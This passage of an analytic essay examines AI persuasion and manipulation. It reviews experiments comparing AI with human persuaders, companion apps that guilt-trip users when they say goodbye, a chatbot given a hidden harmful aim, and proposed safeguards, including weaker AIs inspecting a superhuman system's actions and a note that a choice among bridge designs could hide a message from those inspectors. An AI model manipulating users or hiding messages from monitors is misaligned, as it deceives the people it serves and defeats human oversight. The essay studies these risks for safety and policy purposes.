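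Even at full speed, the AI was far from being able to persuade almost anyone. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of people. Davidad's criterion, which looks for influence that a model of ordinary human interaction fails to predict, gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that such a model expects 34% of opponents to change sides, as the most successful human group would lead it to, and 48% actually do. A rival model that expects 48% predicts better by an average of

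0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.34) + 0.52 × log₂(0.52/0.66) ≈ 0.06 bits

per listener. For the imagined AI, the difference was 2.9 bits. By this measure, a present-day AI looks much more like a good debater than like the AI in the thought experiment.

The experiment also did not test half of what makes that AI troubling, which is that it could have persuaded the same listener of the opposite view. The AI in the experiment argued only for positions the debaters had picked. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to hear the AI argue for or against the same policy, then measure how far apart their opinions ended up. Google DeepMind's team did vary the direction this way, but they reported whether people had moved towards the model's goal and did not measure how far apart the two groups were.

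In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

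The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up found no detectable effect on a new donation from either the AI or the canvassers. An effect that fades within months could still decide a vote held the same week, and nobody knows what would happen if people had such conversations every day.

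These results show that AI can beat experts at persuading strangers by text, but not that it can beat every human persuader in every setting. Everyone had to type, which may suit AI better than canvassers, and nobody could paste in prepared answers. Listeners already trust a family doctor or an old friend, which might give that person an advantage no debater has.

### Predicting a change of mind

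Byrnes expects people to become predictable to a capable AI. Shen and colleagues measured how well four existing models can predict belief change. They gave the models the full text of each conversation about everyday advice and the person's initial rating of a relevant belief, then asked the models to predict the final rating.

The predictions were better than chance but not good. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The best model was typically wrong by 20 points on the 100-point scale, by a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points.

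The task was also easier than the one a manipulator faces. The models could read everything the person had said, including any sign of agreement or doubt, before predicting, while a manipulator has to predict how someone will react before choosing what to say. But Shen and colleagues did not train the models for the task, and all four were older than Claude Opus 4.6, which raised more money than the canvassers. A newer or specially trained system might do much better.

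Giving the models each participant's background and personality test results noticeably improved only one of the four. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had similarly found that information about a listener made the AI only about 0.4 points more persuasive. These results count against the popular idea that an AI can use someone's profile to find an argument they can't resist. But no one in these studies had a long history with the AI, and a year of nightly conversations with a companion app reveals more about a person than a questionnaire does.

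An AI can have a large influence on a population without understanding each listener. The scoring model that chose among 12 replies made some chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive, a difference no single listener would notice. If a company used the same method on millions of voters, it could shift their average opinion without knowing whose minds the method had changed.

### Whether people notice and resist

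Procedural rules often rely on listeners to protect themselves once they know what is going on, but listeners are poor at noticing falsehoods. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, the proportion of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

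Telling people that they are reading an AI's words may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Readers can't learn from such a label what the AI's goals are, what it has left out, or how often it is wrong.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, chat briefly and then announce that it was leaving, and collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies contained what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, from suggestions that the user was leaving too soon to pretended physical restraint. The figure ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish,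 which a public benefit corporation designed for wellbeing, produced no such replies.

The researchers then measured the effect of these messages on people. They asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then choose a goodbye message. Each participant received one of six replies and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The results for three of the replies were:

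- After a polite wish for a calm and peaceful day, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages.
- After a plea that the companion existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 messages.
- After a remark that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

Of the five manipulative replies, the plea is the closest to the guilt trip in the companion app case, and it was the least effective. About a fifth of the people who kept writing after it objected, and one told the companion that it was about to stop existing. The promise of one more thing worked best and drew almost no objections. How much people resent a tactic is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on them.

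Guilt does not seem to explain why people stayed, because the guilt they reported did not account for their extra messages. Enjoyment did not account for them either. Curiosity explained much of the response to the promise of one more thing, while anger led people to write more without staying longer. In a sample of conversations that continued after the manipulative replies, three quarters of the people said again that they were leaving, and many were being polite. This only partly fits Noggle's idea that pressure makes people act against their better judgement, since someone who takes 40 seconds to say a polite goodbye is unlikely to have been overcome by emotion.

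The comparison probably overstates the effect of manipulation, because the polite reply ended the conversation while the others invited an answer. People might have stayed just as long after a harmless question about their evening plans, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test one. Participants also said goodbye because the experiment required it, so they may not have wanted to leave.

Sceptics argue more broadly that people have long overestimated how easy it is to manipulate anyone. In 1957, the market researcher James Vicary claimed that subliminal messages in a cinema had sold more cola, but he later admitted that he had made up the result. These sceptics think that a single conversation rarely changes anyone much, and that the greater danger is that people gradually come to depend on an AI. The effects on policy opinions faded, which supports the claim about single conversations.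 The experiments barely tested the claim about dependence, because the longest conversations lasted less than half an hour and the participants had no earlier relationship with the AI.

The participants were also on their own. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line, but much less often when even one other person disagreed with the group. A man who gets a message from his companion app asking him to stay may have a wife who tells him to come to bed, and a voter who has heard an AI's case for the tram may hear the opposite from a neighbour. People without such company may be much easier to influence than the average participant, and may also be more likely to use a companion app.

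### Changes of belief that people would welcome

Some persuasion by AI seems to benefit the public. In an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the change was still present two months later. Hackenburg and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both cite this experiment. In 2026, Costello and a different group of colleagues reported that AI could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

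The size of the change doesn't show which of these conversations was legitimate. A proceduralist would check whether the AI told the truth and selected evidence fairly, and would expect an AI that promotes a false theory to fail one of these tests. Someone with a substantive standard could add that living in fear of an imaginary plot is bad for people. Both would want to read the conversations, because an AI could also talk someone out of a false belief by inventing evidence or mocking them.

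The restaurant owner's case shows how misleading a measure of influence can be. The AI's truthful warning about the rent lowered her support for her own plan by the equivalent of 50 points on the scale these experiments use, more than three times the average effect of the AI that beat the debaters. A safety test that limited how far an AI may change people's opinions would flag this warning before any of the conversations about policy.

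Researchers could instead compare people's new opinions with what they would think if they were better informed. Shen and colleagues mention one such test, DeliberationBench, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx. It uses the results of deliberative polls, in which people give their opinions before and after studying balanced material and discussing it together. On a range of political topics, AI models tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation had.

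This is about as close as an experiment has come to testing for idealised endorsement, and the result is mildly reassuring. But the organisers of a poll have to decide which material is balanced, and a few days of discussion may not settle a question of values such as inheritance. The comparison also covers only where people end up, so the one-sided answer about the tram would pass if a deliberative poll had favoured the tram.

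## Rules and safeguards that do not wait for a definition

Regulators, developers and users already have to deal with persuasive AI, whether or not philosophers agree on what manipulation is. Societies often protect people without settling such questions. For example, a judge must not hear a case involving her own brother, even if nobody shows that the family tie would influence her. Similar rules for AI could restrict what it sends people, help people resist it, or limit how much influence anyone can gain through it. Lawmakers and developers can also forbid manipulation in general terms and leave the hard cases to whoever applies the rule.

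### Forbidding messages

Davidad suggested that one way to prevent superhuman persuasion is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. AIs of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would inspect each action such a system proposed and reject any they could interpret as a meaningful message. The system could still run a power grid or manufacture vaccines. Because the inspectors would reject every message they recognised, they would not have to distinguish advice from manipulation.

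The ban would stop a superhuman AI from arguing about inheritance or giving a slanted answer about the tram, but only by stopping it from answering at all. The restaurant owner could lose her savings because the AI was not allowed to warn her about the rent. A weaker AI would probably find the same problem if she asked, so the loss would be greatest on questions that only the superhuman AI could answer, including those about the surprising truths that Byrnes wants advanced AI to explain.

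It also assumes that inspectors can separate messages from other actions. Suppose the system designs a bridge and can choose among 1,024 equally good designs. Its choice can carry 10 bits (log₂ 1,024), enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024, and an inspector who doesn't know the code won't detect the message. Most people wouldn't know the code either, but actions can influence them without one. If the system caused a blackout a week before an election, voters might blame the government. A ban on messages would not forbid the blackout, though another rule might.

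The ban would not affect the companion app, because the app is not superhuman. Another participant doubted that such a ban was politically possible, since countries already use persuasive systems against one another and advertisers profit from crossing people's boundaries. This participant wanted protection against anyone who violates a boundary, but davidad's rule restrains only the systems that follow it.

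A milder rule would restrict how an AI talks. A regulator could require AI that campaigns for votes to keep to roughly human speed and length, without deciding which of its arguments were manipulative. The same limit eliminated the AI's lead over elite debaters, but it would also make conversations less informative. The rule that a companion app must let users go once they say goodbye is a similar restriction.

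### Helping people resist

A listener's own resistance can also be a safeguard. On LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of boundaries took place, one commenter argues that people can resist propaganda in a way that they cannot resist a knife. The commenter makes an exception for anyone who could scan a person's brain, predict its future states, and work backwards to the words that would produce the desired result. The commenter compares manipulation without such a scan to breaking an encrypted message, which is possible in theory but impractical.

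This argument is more convincing about controlling a particular person than about influencing a population. A code-breaker with most of a key may still be unable to read anything, but a persuader can profit from a small advantage. For example, someone selling worthless watches to a million people can make money without knowing which of them will buy one.

The same commenter suggests that everyone might have their own AI to defend their boundary. It could find the facts missing from the voter's answer about the tram, or argue the other side of the inheritance question. Another commenter replies that this would require relatively low inequality, since a cheap assistant might be unable to counter a company's best model. Users would also have to trust their defender, because an AI that reads all their conversations and tells them whom to believe is well placed to manipulate them.

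In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler defence that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. They had 488 US adults ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For 238 of the participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then labelled each reply that used a manipulative tactic as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see which phrase contained the tactic, how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

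Participants who saw no labels moved an average of 15.3 points, on a 100-point scale, towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those who saw the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.3. Much of the chatbot's influence seems to have depended on people not knowing what it was doing, which is the assumption behind the sunlight test.

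Even with the labels, most participants did not firmly resist the chatbot. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues tested the labels, the explanations and a summary of the whole conversation together, so they cannot tell which helped most. Everyone took part in a single session and had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether people would stop noticing the warnings over time or use them as a reason to leave.

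A greater difficulty is that the labels came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply it wrote a plan naming its tactic and aim, and the interface relied on that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to supply one. The researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately when they labelled the same 100 replies. A language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Exposing a tactic therefore still requires some agreement about what counts as one.

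Even a much better detector could do harm if manipulation were rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest replies. It will correctly flag 45 replies and wrongly flag 95, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false. The restaurant owner might see a false warning beside the news about her rent and ignore the news. Every participant in the experiment talked with a manipulative chatbot, so the results do not show how false warnings would affect trust in honest advice.

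The labels work best for the companion app, because the interface can highlight the app's plea not to be left alone. They help the voter less, since an interface cannot highlight a fact that the AI left out. The inheritance debate may not contain a tactic to label either, though the interface could remind the listener that somebody assigned the AI its side.

Knowing about an influence may not be enough to escape it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure sometimes made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. They also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure users that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. They suggest that in serious cases the interface should help users leave.

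### Limiting the power itself

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because he can act on his own choices only as long as the master stays kind. A person has what Pettit calls freedom as non-domination when nobody holds uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not anyone would use that power.

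Boundary norms for AI have mostly followed a different tradition. Davidad has said his phrase "night watchman" comes from Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud. A night watchman acts when somebody crosses a boundary. Pettit would also object to a watchman who could enter anyone's house whenever he liked and answered to nobody.

His view plausibly explains what is troubling about the inheritance debate. The AI's premises are true and its listener may reason well, so we keep failing to find a fault in the conversation. But whoever assigns the AI its side can largely decide what the listener will believe. If the AI talks to most of a country, its owner has that power over the country, even if the owner has never used it and intends to use it well. The same objection applies to the humans-who-like-paperclips if they can win every election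 by argument.

Pettit does not object to power that the people subject to it can control. A judge can send someone to prison, but she has to follow the law and the prisoner can appeal. Similarly, a company might be allowed to keep a very persuasive AI if outsiders could inspect the AI's instructions and the public could change the rules on its use. Governments could also limit how many people any one system advises.

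A small calculation shows how much that last limit could matter. Suppose 60% of voters consult one AI, and its owner could get 5% of them to switch sides. That would switch 3% of all votes (0.6 × 0.05) and change the gap between the sides by six percentage points, because each switched vote leaves one side and joins the other. If ten companies shared the same voters equally, each could change the gap by only 0.6 points, and some of their efforts might cancel out. The protection would be much weaker if all ten built their products on the same model.

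None of this requires anyone to classify an argument as manipulative. Pettit counts manipulation as a form of interference, so a complete theory of domination would still need a definition of it. But a regulator could avoid defining it by measuring how reliably a system changes people's minds by any method, as existing experiments do. This measure would include honest persuasion, but a limit on power can be broader than a ban on manipulation because it does not imply that anyone has done wrong.

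Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that freedom depends on how likely other people are to interfere, not just on whether they could. A strong neighbour could break down someone's door, but this hardly matters if he almost certainly won't. Few people would say that an eloquent teacher dominates her pupils. Pettit's defenders can answer that pupils have other teachers and parents can complain to the school. For an AI, however, someone still has to decide how much persuasive power is too much, and a low limit would also make the AI worse at correcting dangerous mistakes.

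The approach works well for the companion app if the user has become dependent on it. A right to move his conversation history to a rival app would give him an alternative if he disliked how this one treated him. The approach is much less useful against a weak app with many competitors that tries a guilt trip once. It doesn't rule out the single slanted answer about the tram either, although it would limit how many voters received the same answer. It allows the AI to warn the restaurant owner about her rent, since she can ignore the warning and open the restaurant anyway.

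### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains a direct prohibition. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
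- It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

The requirement of a subliminal or deceptive technique is procedural. "Manipulative" might be too, but the Act does not define it. A court needs some theory of rational agency to decide whether a system has impaired someone's ability to choose, and it needs a view of what is bad for people before it can recognise significant harm. The Act also compares the person's decision with the one they would otherwise have taken, which resembles the silent baseline. That condition alone would count against the honest warning about the rent, but the warning is lawful because it leaves the owner better able to decide.

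The ban is narrow because it covers only systems that meet every condition. A guilt trip that keeps a user up for an extra half hour probably does not cause significant harm, though the Act's introductory recitals recognise that harm can build up over time. The slanted answer about the tram may mislead a voter without causing harm that a court would consider significant. Lawmakers may have good reason to keep the ban narrow, since a law against every misleading selection of facts would threaten ordinary politics.

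The recitals also mention techniques that people know about but cannot control or resist. A regulator could try to apply this to the AI that argues so well about inheritance, but would then have to treat honest argument as manipulative because it worked so well, and explain how the conclusion harmed anybody.

In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission tries to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. Under the guidelines, persuasion is open about its objectives, supplies relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Manipulation usually works covertly and often exploits psychological weaknesses. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques during training even if nobody intended it, so regulators don't have to ask whether software has intentions. But they must still decide which information was relevant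 and which tendencies are weaknesses. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

### What developers tell their models

A court can examine one system for months, but a chatbot has to decide what to say in seconds, so Anthropic leaves much of the judgement to its AI model, Claude. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 allows it to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude should also be suspicious of any influence it is exerting that it would not be comfortable disclosing, which is close to Breakey's sunlight test.

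The constitution has substantive rules as well as these procedural ones. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses, and it may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Companies that build products with Claude may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency. This would rule out the companion app's guilt trip. Claude may argue one side of the inheritance question if a user asks for a debate, because such arguments do not count as sincere claims under the constitution.

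Asking Claude to judge lets it fit the rule to the circumstances, such as whether a person wanted a frank opinion or whether fear suits the danger they face. But Claude is then judging its own words. If training had given it a subtle preference for one conclusion, that preference could also affect which emotional appeals it judged relevant. This is a version of Byrnes's worry that an AI would sincerely class whatever it wanted to say as counsel. Anthropic therefore needs to check Claude's judgements by some means other than asking Claude.

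*Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented OpenAI's first set of rules for its models, included the simpler default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". This is close to davidad's message ban, applied to opinions, and is hard to reconcile with warning the restaurant owner. A critic quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objected that if information changes someone's mind, "that is a feature". A commenter there proposed that the AI separate facts from values and tell people which action follows from a particular value. On inheritance, it could explain which policy best serves equal opportunity and which best serves family loyalty, and leave the user to weigh the two values.

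OpenAI dropped this default in later versions of its *Model Spec*. In the 2025 version, the company promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". "Targeted" and "scaled" describe how someone uses a model, but the promise about autonomy depends on what autonomy means, and OpenAI does not explain how to recognise when a model has undermined it. Under the spec, a model should also default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible for a request about weapons, but in a conversation silence can leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected.

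OpenAI's rules are most useful where they name particular behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section to its spec in October 2025 that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Neither users nor outside developers can override it. The section rests on a value judgement that some attachments to software are bad for people, but it can be applied to an AI companion's guilt trip without defining manipulation. OpenAI revised the spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify what kinds of relationship are appropriate between the assistant and teenagers.

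In March 2026, OpenAI also changed one of its models to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In the experiment on companion apps, a similar hint that there was more to say had worked best at keeping people from leaving. A developer can remove such phrases without deciding whether they manipulate anyone. But a system trained to hold people's attention may find another phrase that works just as well.

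### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind defines harmful manipulation by both its method and its result. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes it as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Beneficial persuasion, by her definition, uses facts and evidence to help people make choices that align with their own interests. She contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision that improves their wellbeing with one that uses fear to pressure them into a harmful decision.

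These definitions leave out cases where a bad method has a good result, or the reverse. An AI might frighten a man into having a cancer test that saves his life, or give him accurate facts that lead him to refuse it. Under the definitions, frightening him isn't harmful manipulation, because the result is good, but it isn't rational persuasion either. The eight true facts about the tram are also hard to classify, because the AI uses evidence to mislead the voter, and the result may not affect his interests.

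Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, applies to a model's abilities rather than its individual messages. A model reaches the framework's threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

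This threshold is almost entirely substantive. It refers to "manipulative capabilities", and the framework defines harmful manipulation as a risk from models with such capabilities, but that definition does not explain how they differ from honest persuasiveness. The AI in the inheritance debate might reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to cause enough harm. The companion app's guilt trip and the slanted answer about one tram line would almost certainly fall below it, as they should under a policy meant for disasters.

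Google DeepMind measures what a model can do before anyone misuses it, which comes closer to Pettit's concern with power than a ban on particular acts does. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it. But the main purpose is to stop other people from misusing the model. The requirement does not cover internal use, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient.

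The company may also judge a release less risky if similar models with weak safeguards are already public. This makes sense for estimating how much harm one more release would add. But it would not reassure someone concerned about domination, because people are no less subject to one company's power when a second company has the same power over them.

Google DeepMind's own governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, welcomes several of its changes but criticises it for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Pettit's slave could make a similar complaint about even a careful and well-meaning master. An outside body with the power to block a release would partly answer this complaint, but it too would have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation, or how much power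 to persuade is too much.
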